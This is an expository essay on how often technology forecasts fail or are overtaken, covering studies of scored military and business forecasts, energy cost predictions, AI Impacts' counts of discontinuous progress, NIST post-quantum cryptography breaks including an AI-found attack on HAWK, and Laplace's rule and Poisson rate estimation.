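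The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensors scored 0.95 and those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, but those about weapons aimed at visible targets scored only 0.50. Kott and Perconti grouped the categories into information technologies, which averaged 0.87, and physical ones, which averaged 0.65. A gap this large would arise by chance in about 0.4% or 3.5% of cases, depending on whether half-true statements are counted as correct. Those percentages assume that the statements are independent, which is doubtful because 33 of them drew on a single book.

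Some of their choices probably affected the score. They left out statements too vague to assess, and they removed the forecasters' qualifications. For example, "It is possible, if research makes enough progress, that X will be available" became "X will be available". The forecaster was then scored as if they had been certain, with full credit if X arrived and a miss if it didn't, even though they might have expected X not to arrive.

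Kott and Perconti contrast their result with that of Fye and co-workers (2013), who counted a forecast as successful only if it missed the actual year of the event by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2010 would pass if the event happened between 2004 and 2016. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of those eleven or more years ahead. Fye and co-workers excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers.

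The gap between 14% and 76% comes largely from different scoring rules. Suppose a technology predicted for 2010 appeared in 2002. Kott and Perconti's rule would count the forecast as a full success because the technology existed by the target date, while Fye's rule would count it as a failure, just as if the technology had never appeared. Neither percentage measures how often progress was faster than expected.

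### Technologies that nobody predicted

Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that forecasts missed, and they regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. An army may suffer more from failing to foresee a weapon than from waiting for one that never comes.

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked for both kinds of error in the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* chose, after consulting leading experts, in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. Funk looked up the sales of each, mostly for 2015. Four had sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart electricity grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million, and seven were too vague to score.

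He then searched the business press for technologies introduced since 2003 whose markets had passed $10 billion by 2015 but which had never been on the magazine's lists. He found eight, including smartphones at $400 billion, cloud computing at $175 billion and tablet computers at $60 billion. The editors had picked four of the twelve large markets he identified, and he doesn't claim to have found them all.

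But leaving a technology off a list of ten a year doesn't mean the editors thought it unlikely to succeed. They may have expected smartphones to succeed but found nanowires more interesting, so Funk's eight omissions can't count as overturned expectations without further evidence. The count also depends on how technologies are defined. Cloud computing counted as missed although the list included grid computing, a related way of sharing computers over a network. And sales in 2015 don't show whether a prediction was wrong or just early. Natural language processing, which the magazine picked in 2001, had sales of $1–5 billion a year in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT made it famous.

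Researchers could count surprises in both directions if forecasters also said what would *not* happen. Kott and Perconti cite one small study in which forecasters did this. In 1981, Parente and Anderson-Parente's forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. By 2011, 5 of the 18 predictions had proved wrong. If a development occurred after forecasters had confidently predicted it would not, that would be an upward surprise. Eighteen predictions from one field are too few to establish a base rate, but a larger collection of the same design that included probabilities would be enough.

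| Study | Rule for a success | Result | How the rule treats an early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Judges' average rating of 2 or better | About 45% of 100 | Success |
| Fye and co-workers | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% at eleven years or more | Failure if outside the window |
| Kott and Perconti | Tested, on sale or in trial use by 2020 | Average score of 0.76 for 81 | Success |
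| Funk | Sales above $10 billion, mostly by 2015 | 4 of 33 scorable picks | Success |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | Prediction that it would or wouldn't occur was right | 13 of 18 | Failure if they had predicted it wouldn't occur |

### Muehlhauser's objections

Muehlhauser doubts that success rates like these reveal much about long-range forecasting. His later review for Open Philanthropy gives examples of the vague wording that scorers have to interpret. Forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. They also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it's unclear whether a program that can only pass IQ tests would qualify. Albright's judges differed greatly in how many predictions they accepted, and agreed least on the ambiguous ones.

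Without probabilities, nobody can tell whether the forecasters were calibrated, and it is also hard to know how difficult their predictions were. Anyone can score well by predicting the obvious, such as a world population above five billion in ten years' time. Muehlhauser would like to compare Kahn and Wiener's forecasts with a 1967 poll of experts on the same hundred innovations, but nobody took one. Where there are data, simple extrapolation could provide a similar baseline. Fye's group compared the forecasts it collected with randomly generated ones, but Muehlhauser finds this unconvincing.

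The forecasters also had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or funded even the best-known long-range forecasting exercises had apparently never checked the results. The track record of forecasters who didn't expect to be checked may be a poor guide to the accuracy of those who do.

These objections weaken the overall percentages more than they weaken comparisons within a single collection. Albright found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than forecasts about other fields, and so did Kott and Perconti. Within each collection, the same judges applied the same rule to every field, so the difference doesn't depend on how strict the rule was. The information technology forecasts may still have been easier to get right, as "pervasive business use of computers" was a safer prediction in 1967 than human hibernation.

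### Energy costs: experts and models compared

Energy technology is a better test because experts gave probability ranges for future costs and researchers later recorded the actual costs. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) says that reviews of such forecasts frequently find serious overconfidence, with outcomes falling outside the ranges too often.

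Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' ranges with those of four simple statistical models. They used costs in 2019 for the six technologies that had both expert forecasts and recorded costs. The models rely on one of two regularities:

- *Wright's law* says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. At 20% per doubling, three doublings bring the cost down to 51% of its starting value.
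- *Moore's law*, in the general form used here, says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. At 10% a year, the cost after ten years is 35% of its starting value.

If production grows at a constant rate, Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast. When production doubles every two years, a cost that falls 20% with each doubling falls about 10.6% a year. A subsidy that speeds up construction would lower the forecast cost under Wright's law but leave it unchanged under Moore's.

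Meng and colleagues found that the models' ranges contained the 2019 costs much more often than the experts' did. The ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they should have contained the actual cost nine times in ten. The models' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by the Italian climate research centre CMCC. The researchers warn against concluding that models are generally better, because they could compare only a few technologies over at most ten years.

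For five of the six technologies, the central estimates of 2019 costs from both experts and models were too high. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policies and by social and market forces. The models were based on past data, so they couldn't predict this change.

Finding that five of six central estimates were too high is weaker evidence of a general bias than it sounds. A well-calibrated forecaster's central estimate is too high half the time, so with six independent technologies, at least five estimates would be too high about 11% of the time (7 cases in 64). These technologies also shared the same policies and markets, so they provide fewer than six independent tests. And a cost below the central estimate overturns the expectation only if it also falls below the bottom of the range, which the forecaster gave a 5% chance.

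Other comparisons have also found that forecasts of clean technology costs were too pessimistic. Quartz reports that Gambhir compared several 2014 forecasts for offshore wind with later costs, which fell much faster than any of the forecasts predicted. It mentions a similar pattern for solar power and onshore wind. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. A 2022 forecasting tournament that covered AI also produced scored forecasts of climate technology.

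But solar panels and wind turbines alone give a one-sided view of energy forecasts. The nuclear explosives on Kahn and Wiener's list never became a source of power. Nano solar cells, which *Technology Review* picked in 2003, had sales below $100 million when Funk looked them up. Funk also points out that scientists proposed nuclear fusion as a power source in the 1920s and invented its most common reactor design in the 1950s, and that many are still optimistic about it. Cost studies tend to miss such disappointments because a technology needs a record of sales before anyone can compare its price with a forecast.

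Experts may do better if researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics rather than its future costs. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. They then used the rates at which costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings to project costs. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This result is weaker than it may appear, because the costs of all three technologies were already known when Sievert's group ran the test.

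## Counting jumps in records of performance

Researchers can score energy cost forecasts because experts published them, but for most technologies nobody wrote down what they expected. Records of what those technologies achieved are easier to find. An analyst can extend the past trend in such a record, use it in place of a forecast, and measure how far ahead of the trend a new advance came. This gives a count of discontinuities, or jumps, that includes only upward departures from the trend.

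### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes four main steps:

1. *Choose a measure.* Someone studying the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, could look at the weight of cotton each worker gins in a day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth, or the number of injuries. In practice the choice depended heavily on which data the researchers could find.
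2. *Fit the past rate.* They treat progress as linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year), and take the average rate between the first and last points of the trend so far. After one jump they keep the old rate. They accept a faster one only after two fast steps in a row.
3. *Convert the new advance into years of progress at the past rate.*
4. *Judge whether the break is clear.* A jump of at least 100 years is *large*. It is *robust* if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a new point far from the fitted line is less surprising.

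The third step uses the formula

jump in years = (new record − last record) / past rate − years since the last record.

Because of the subtraction, a century without progress followed by a century's worth all at once counts as no jump.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* applies this method to superconductors, using a linear trend. The record rose from about 4 K in 1911 to 35 K in 1986, or 0.41 K a year, and then reached 93 K in 1987. That 58 K rise would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took one, so it put the record about 140 years ahead of the trend.

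Up to 1973, the record had risen by about 0.30 K a year. At that rate, the gain of nearly 12 K made by the 35 K material of 1986 would have taken 39 years. It took 13, so the material represents a jump of 26 years. Katja Grace of AI Impacts notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that this first material was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons. It broke the supposed 30 K ceiling, but only the 93 K material of the following year, found after the ceiling was broken, counts as a large robust jump. Someone counting large jumps would therefore pick a different discovery from someone counting overturned expectations.

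The Eiffel Tower shows why the fourth step matters. Its lead of roughly 10,000 years is based on the average growth in record height since about 10,000 BC, which is only 1.4 centimetres a year. For most of the four thousand years before the tower, nobody had built anything taller than the tallest pyramid. There was hardly a trend to depart from, so the tower isn't among the large robust jumps.

### What the count found

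AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of more than ten years, spread over 20 of the trends. Of these jumps, 39 were large, and 14 of the large ones were also robust. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large and robust jump. The 14 jumps came from ten events, because one event can break several related records. The Pyramid of Djoser, for instance, counts in three trends for the height of structures.

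| Year | Event | Record | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Same | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude | 227 |
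| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | Yttrium-based cuprate | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

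Over about a thousand years before nuclear weapons, explosives improved from half to about twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT.

Before the first telegraph cable, a message from New York to London took more than a week by ship. The cable carried 98 words in 16 hours, and it failed after about a month. At that speed, a ship would have been quicker for any message longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts based its measurement on a 140-character message, for which the cable was a huge advance.

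Four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic, and Grace has an explanation for at least two of them. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed the fastest ocean liners reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners, so sixteen years of steady improvement in aircraft showed up in the Atlantic record all at once.

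Missiles had to pass a similar threshold, because a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight and must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The previous record for the crossing, set by an aeroplane, was 288 knots. Anyone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted that the first one with enough range would break the record by a wide margin.

Many well-known advances caused no robust jump. AI Impacts found none in the performance of particle accelerators, the capacity of transatlantic cables, or either of its two AI trends (chess ratings and image recognition). Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton ginned per worker, but the earlier data are too poor to be sure of that trend.

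Jumps of all sizes were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. People rarely build a ship merely to make it large, and Grace wonders whether jumps are more likely in qualities that nobody is working hard to maximise. She hasn't tested this, but if it's true, a rate taken from these trends will be too high for a measure that a whole industry competes to improve.

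### Two yearly rates from the same data

AI Impacts calculated the rate of large robust jumps in two ways. Averaging the rates of the individual trends gives 0.001 jumps a year, or 0.1%, with short trends counting as much as long ones. Dividing the total number of jumps by the total number of years across all trends gives about 0.02% a year, and the longest trends have the most weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has one in 10,000 years. Their yearly rates are 1% and 0.01%, which average about 0.5%. Pooling the two records gives two jumps in 10,100 years, or about 0.02% a year, which is about 25 times lower than the average.

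The researchers warn that the pooled rate depends heavily on how often a trend begins with thousands of years of poor data. Their altitude record goes back some 350,000 years. They also don't specify which jumps the 0.02% covers. If it covers all 88, the trends add up to about 440,000 years, and the rate for the 14 large robust jumps alone would be only about 0.003%. If it covers just the 14, the trends add up to about 70,000 years. The first reading is more likely, because the altitude record alone is longer than 70,000 years. For a modern technology, the average over trends is the better starting point, because it gives less weight to the long period when people weren't competing for altitude records.

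Jumps can also be counted per data point instead of per year. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large robust jumps. If a technology sets ten new records in a decade and each has a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one is about 13%. At a rate of 0.1% a year, the chance over the same decade is about 1%. The estimates differ because many of the old trends went decades or centuries between records. A forecaster has to decide whether jumps depend on the passage of time or on the number of attempts, which can't be determined from the totals.

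These frequencies are only a loose upper bound because of how AI Impacts found its trends. Its researchers wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they happen, so they collected about ninety suggestions from friends and readers, offered a reward for good ones, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. The true frequencies could still be higher, because the researchers studied some trends for only a limited period and may have missed jumps outside it. Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because the team found many where it wasn't particularly looking for them.

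The "robust" label is her own judgement. She expects errors in the details but would be surprised if a more careful study added or removed more than three of the ten events.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies, from aviation to roller coasters, from a general Wikipedia list. The list's editors had no obvious reason to favour technologies with jumps. Sempere read briefly about each technology and judged that 19 had progressed discontinuously, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the actual or possible jumps as big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. They include printing, radar, cheap aluminium and PCR, a method of copying DNA.

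Sempere then assumed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves 4 of the 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. An AI Impacts researcher compared the two projects and found that eight technologies on Sempere's list were also in the earlier investigation, and three of those had a large robust jump. This fits the assumption, though eight cases are too few to confirm it.

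Sempere's individual ratings are open to dispute. He rated the transistor's jump as big because of the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible. Critics replied that the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than the existing type, and that the number of computations a dollar could buy grew at about the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. Sempere thought AI Impacts' test excluded real jumps, such as the fall in book prices after Europeans began printing, merely because the data were poor.

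To get a yearly rate, he measured how long each technology had existed before its first big jump. He left out printing, and he counted from 1750 for technologies older than that. For the other 11, the time ranged from 13 years for PCR to 163 for the car, with a mean of 88 years, which he converted to about 1% a year.

That rate applies only to technologies that have a big jump at some point, because only they contribute to the mean. The other 38 also went through years in which a jump could have happened and didn't. Suppose they had 150 such years each (a figure chosen for illustration). They add 38 × 150 = 5,700 quiet years to the 969 years that the 11 spent waiting, so the rate is

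11 / (969 + 5,700) = 0.16% a year,

about a seventh of the rate from the waits alone. A forecaster rarely knows in advance that a technology will have a big jump, so the lower figure is usually the relevant one.

Sempere made this kind of correction himself. He multiplied the 10% of technologies that have a large robust jump by 1% a year, which gives 0.1% a year for a technology we know nothing else about. This equals AI Impacts' average over trends, but the match is weak confirmation because his assumption that a third of the big jumps would qualify apparently came from AI Impacts' 32%, and the two projects cover very different periods.

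### How the measure and the curve affect the answer

The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. This figure comes from a comparison with British warships, because AI Impacts had no complete record of the largest ships of all kinds. Grace points out that the warships grew more like a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it is vertical at a definite date, in this case in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and the eleven jumps in tonnage otherwise found in the warships' own record disappear.

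The hyperbola fits the past better, but it would have been a terrible forecast. Extrapolated from 1858, it predicts ships of unlimited size within about a decade, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an earlier study, Sempere used length instead of tonnage and put the *Great Eastern* 41 years ahead. The results differ partly because the ship was about five times as heavy as any before it, and a ship five times as heavy with the same proportions is only 1.7 times as long. Sempere also counted the years until a longer ship appeared, in 1899, which nobody could have known in 1858, while AI Impacts uses only data from before the jump.

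He found the same sensitivity in records for travelling round the world. The first flight to take the record, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of the trend if progress is measured in days saved, and 40.5 years ahead if it is measured as the percentage saved. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the figures are 1 year and 27.5 years. Percentages make more sense here, because a trend in days saved eventually predicts negative journey times.

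The jump in superconductors also looks smaller on an exponential trend. The record temperature grew by about 2.8% a year between 1911 and 1986, and at that rate 93 K came only about 33 years early, compared with 140 years on a linear trend. Nuclear weapons were far ahead of either trend, by 7,000 years if growth is assumed to be exponential and 3.8 million years if it is assumed to be linear. A cautious investigator could count a jump as large only if it is large on every curve that someone might reasonably have drawn at the time.

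Measuring jumps in years also makes them rarer in fast-moving fields, as one reader of the AI Impacts study objected. If performance improves by 1% a year, an advance that multiplies it by 2.7 is a century ahead. If performance doubles every two years, an advance must multiply it by 32 to be ten years ahead, and by about a million billion to be a century ahead. A fast-moving field can therefore have large advances but few jumps of many years.

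### Money and surprise

Some jumps happened because somebody suddenly spent far more than before. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have built the *Great Eastern* mainly because he wanted to, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away with small, inaccurate projectiles meant to frighten people. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no good reason to.

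A forecaster can estimate the chance of a sudden rise in spending separately, but should still include it in the overall chance of a jump. Some commentators want to keep jumps caused by spending apart from technological surprises, because an analyst can often see how much money a field already has and judge whether anyone could multiply it. A field that already attracts enormous sums also has less room for a sudden increase. But the analyst has to know about the spending, and the Manhattan Project was secret. The project also needed a new physical effect as well as money, because no budget could have made a chemical explosive 2,000 times as powerful.

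A more basic objection is that a change can follow a smooth curve and still surprise people. One critic of Sempere's count argued that with enough archival work and hindsight, almost anything looks continuous. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, and a few specialists were watching it, but most governments did not act as if they had seen the rise coming. The critic thought investigators should ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, as the arrival of large European ships was for the Aztecs, even though those ships had developed gradually in Europe.

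Sempere answered that he hadn't explained jumps away like this. He counted radar as a big discontinuity because it improved so fast during the Second World War, even though it went through many versions. He added that if he had been too eager to find smooth curves, his 24% would be too low.

That defends his count, but it doesn't show that the jumps were surprises. People could have predicted the jump made by the 1957 missile, and steady growth may astonish an outsider who never saw the graph. The AI Impacts and Sempere rates estimate only how often a forecaster who extended the trend would have been badly wrong in one direction.

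### Jumps and lasting changes of slope

After a jump, progress may return to its old rate, which leaves the record a fixed number of years ahead of the earlier trend. If progress instead continues at a faster rate, the lead keeps growing.

AI Impacts estimates that the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 K a year before the cuprates and 5.7 K a year afterwards, about 14 times as fast. At the new rate, each year adds about 13 years to the lead over the old trend, so even without an initial jump the record would be about 140 years ahead after 11 years.

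The AI Impacts procedure can miss a change of this kind if new records come often. Suppose progress becomes 14 times as fast. If the next record comes a year later, it is 13 years ahead of the old trend and counts as a jump. If it comes after a month, it is only about one year ahead and doesn't count. If another record follows a month later, it is also only about one year ahead of what the old trend would predict from the previous record, so it doesn't count either. The procedure soon treats the faster rate as the new trend.

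When jet-powered cars arrived, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year to rising by 164. But no car was ever more than ten years ahead of a single straight trend through all the records. AI Impacts finds jumps of 12 to 25 years only if it divides the history into several shorter trends.

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the link may come from the method, since a sudden increase in the rate can itself produce a point far above the old trend.

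Fast progress can also stop. The Pyramid of Djoser was 62.5 metres high, and within about a century Egyptian builders had reached 146.5 metres. Then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

The steep slope for superconductors didn't last at ordinary pressure either. (AI Impacts' figure of 5.7 K a year appears to include the high-pressure hydrogen sulphide result of 2015.) The record rose by 14 K a year between 1986 and 1993. From then until the 151 K report of 2026, it rose by an average of about 0.55 K a year, close to the rate before the cuprates. A forecaster who extended the 1986–1993 slope would have expected a room-temperature superconductor by about 2005.

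## Turning a count into a probability

Forecasters still have to turn counts of past jumps or missed forecasts into probabilities. Cryptography is a good field to practise on because a public competition produced a complete, dated list of expert claims, including the ones that held up.

### Sixty-nine claims of security

In 2017 the US standards body NIST posted 69 complete submissions to a competition for *post-quantum* cryptography, methods that should stay secure even against quantum computers. Most encrypt messages, and some produce digital signatures, which show who sent a message. NIST required every scheme to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, a standard cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Each team claimed that its scheme met this requirement, and researchers around the world then tried to prove the teams wrong.

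Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted the schemes that attackers had broken by 1 November 2023.

| Group | Schemes | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Survived round one (to January 2019) | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Survived, and NIST chose them for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Survived, but NIST dropped them | 20 | 2 | 10% |

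He calls a scheme broken if someone has publicly shown that, in the smallest version proposed, the security its designers aimed for is easier to defeat than AES-128. He judges the original 2017 design, ignores repairs and software bugs, and counts doubtful cases as unbroken. The true failure rate could therefore be much higher.

A scheme can count as "broken" even if no one could carry out the attack in practice. For 20 of the 33 broken schemes, someone had demonstrated an attack or shown that it takes no longer than normal decryption. For the other 13, there are only estimates of how many operations an attack would take. These range from 2³⁵, which a laptop can do, to about 1/128 of the number needed to break AES-128, which is still more than anyone can do. If only the 20 count, the share broken falls to 29% of all submissions and 13% of those that survived round one.

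Each team presumably expected its own scheme to survive, so a break overturned that team's expectation, but perhaps not the field's. Bernstein had estimated, from the 15 submissions to the late-1990s competition that produced AES, that about a third of new schemes are broken within a year. At that rate, attackers would have broken about 25 of the 69 schemes in round one, which lasted roughly thirteen months, and they actually broke 21. A forecaster who knew nothing about the designs could therefore have predicted the total fairly well.

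### The yearly rate and how it fell

If a scheme has a constant hazard rate h, the share of such schemes that survive t years is e^(−ht). This gives

h = −ln(share surviving) / t.

About 52% of the 69 schemes survived for 5.9 years, so the hazard h is 0.65 / 5.9, or 11% a year. Of the 48 schemes that got through round one, 75% survived another 4.75 years, so their hazard is 0.29 / 4.75, or 6% a year.

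The rate at which schemes are broken can fall even if no scheme becomes safer. Suppose that half the schemes in a competition are weak, with a 50% chance of being broken each year, and half are strong, with a 2% chance. In the first year, 26% are broken. By the fourth year, most of the weak ones are gone, and about 8% of the remaining schemes are broken that year.

The 6% figure is an average over very different years. Ten of the twelve later breaks come from papers first posted in 2020, and the other two from 2022 papers.

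| Period | Unbroken at the start | Broken | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 to January 2019 | 69 | 21 | 33% |
| February 2019 to December 2020 | 48 | 10 | 12% |
| January 2021 to October 2023 | 38 | 2 | 2% |

For a scheme that has already survived three years of attacks, 2% is a better starting point than 11%. But the rate may have fallen partly because few people attack a scheme that NIST has dropped, and the record doesn't show how much of the fall reflects real strength.

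A count of breaks also misses gradual losses of security. *Selected Algorithm 2022 OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Carrier, Meyer-Hilfiger and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an attack makes the smallest version of Kyber, which NIST has standardised as ML-KEM, about 11 times easier to break than NIST recommends, and the two larger versions about 4,000 to 5,000 times easier. The paper calls its cost model simplistic, and the estimated weakening isn't a clear break, so the count leaves it out.

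Such losses can add up. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) gives the example of a 2010 proposal that was supposed to take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations to break. Many papers each removed a little of that margin, and the proposal is now nowhere near that strength. (Bernstein, who writes the blog, campaigns against using ML-KEM without an older method alongside it.)

### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed partly by researchers at Leiden University, which described the case in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It is in a separate NIST competition for additional signatures, so it isn't one of the 69. It and eight other schemes advanced to the third round on 14 May 2026, according to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

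On 28 July the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

HAWK's security depends on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. To recover the secret key, an attacker has to find short distances in the grid, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that two researchers had proved in 2025 that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would halve the size of the problem, but nobody knew of such a symmetry in HAWK until Claude found one.

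The attack reduces the number of operations needed to break HAWK-512 from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸. NIST estimates that breaking AES-128 takes 2¹⁴³ operations, so HAWK-512 meets Bernstein's definition of broken, although nobody can carry out 2¹⁰⁸ operations. The researchers recovered keys only for a smaller version, HAWK-256.

According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Its supervisor was not an expert in lattice cryptography and gave mostly practical advice, such as which software libraries to use.

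The withdrawal came 76 days after NIST's announcement. Over that period, the nine schemes accumulated 1.9 *scheme-years* of exposure. The chance that at least one of them would be broken in that time was about 11% at a rate of 6% a year, and about 4% at 2% a year, so the event was unusual but not astonishing. NIST had also expressed doubts about HAWK. In its May report, it praised HAWK's performance but encouraged further study of its security assumptions (quoted in Saarinen 2026, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*). The attack exploited the structure that NIST had singled out.

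Another AI result may change Bernstein's table. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 code-breaking tasks for AI models, includes KINDI, one of the 20 schemes that NIST dropped after they survived round one. A later Anthropic model, Mythos 5, recovered KINDI's secret key by observing how the scheme's code reacts when it decrypts messages. If that attack meets Bernstein's definition, the totals become 34 of 69 and 13 of 48, and failures among the 20 dropped schemes rise from 2 to 3.

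### Announced breaks that failed

In May 2026 Ming-Xing Luo, a researcher in Chengdu, claimed that a modest-sized quantum computer could break ML-KEM, HAWK and several other cryptographic schemes. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a simple objection from Ivezic and his colleague Jasmine Sandler. Luo's attack on ML-KEM solves for a quantity computed from the public key, but that quantity is the same whatever the secret is, so finding it can't reveal the secret.

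Daniel Apon, a former NIST cryptographer, confirmed the flaw. Thomas Espitau, who co-wrote a paper that Luo relied on, found that the attack also produces the wrong kind of mathematical object, and that Luo had credited the paper with a result it doesn't contain. All this took eight days. The episode counts as a failed claim, and ML-KEM remains among the schemes that nobody has clearly broken.

In June four other researchers conjectured an attack on HAWK that would have been far faster than Anthropic's. It depended on four unproven assumptions, and they said they weren't yet claiming a break. Saarinen built much of the attack in two days with AI help and tested it on toy versions of HAWK. If the conjecture was right, doubling the size of the scheme should have made the attack about eight times slower. Instead, the quantity that controls its running time grew about 360-fold, and he traced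 the problem to one of the four assumptions.

A different attack broke HAWK three weeks later. Anyone who had counted the June paper as a break would have been right that HAWK was insecure, but for the wrong reason. A third claim, against the Classic McEliece scheme, is still open, and Saarinen has found neither convincing evidence for it nor a refutation.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Ten of the 28 schemes that NIST chose failed, or 36%. Using a raw share like this as a probability can give absurd results when the sample is small. One failure in one case would imply that failure is certain, and no failures in five cases would imply that it's impossible.

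The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a remedy in the eighteenth century. Treat every possible failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, and then update on the cases. If s of n cases failed, the chance that the next one fails is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the same as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. The estimated chance of failure is then 67% after one failure in one case, and 14% after none in five. The same starting assumption gives a range that has a 95% chance of containing the underlying rate.

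| Group | Raw share | Rule of succession | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions (33 of 69) | 48% | 48% | 36–59% |
| Survived round one (12 of 48) | 25% | 26% | 15–39% |
| NIST chose them (10 of 28) | 36% | 37% | 21–54% |
| NIST dropped them (2 of 20) | 10% | 14% | 3–30% |

The rule barely changes the estimates for the larger groups. But the interval for the schemes NIST chose overlaps the interval for those it dropped, so the gap between 36% and 10% is less certain than it looks. Bernstein calculated that picking 28 of the 48 survivors at random would have had less than a 1% chance of giving a result as bad as NIST's. He added that this calculation wrongly treats the schemes as independent, since four closely related ones fell to the same attack.

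With no cases to count, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of failure. That may be tolerable for an untested encryption scheme, but it's far too high for the claim that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine. A forecaster who knows something about a wider class can choose the imaginary cases to match that class's failure rate. For example, about a third of the schemes in the AES competition were broken within a year, so a forecast of a new scheme's first year could add one imaginary failure and two imaginary successes.

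### Estimating a rate over time

The rule of succession works for a list of cases that each fail or hold. For events that can happen at any moment, such as a jump in a performance record, forecasters usually use a *Poisson process*, in which events happen independently at a constant rate r. The chance of no event during an exposure t is then e^(−rt).

The rate itself is uncertain, and a *gamma distribution* is a convenient way to describe that uncertainty. It amounts to starting with a imaginary events in b imaginary units of exposure. After k real events in a real exposure E, the estimate is

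r = (a + k) / (b + E).

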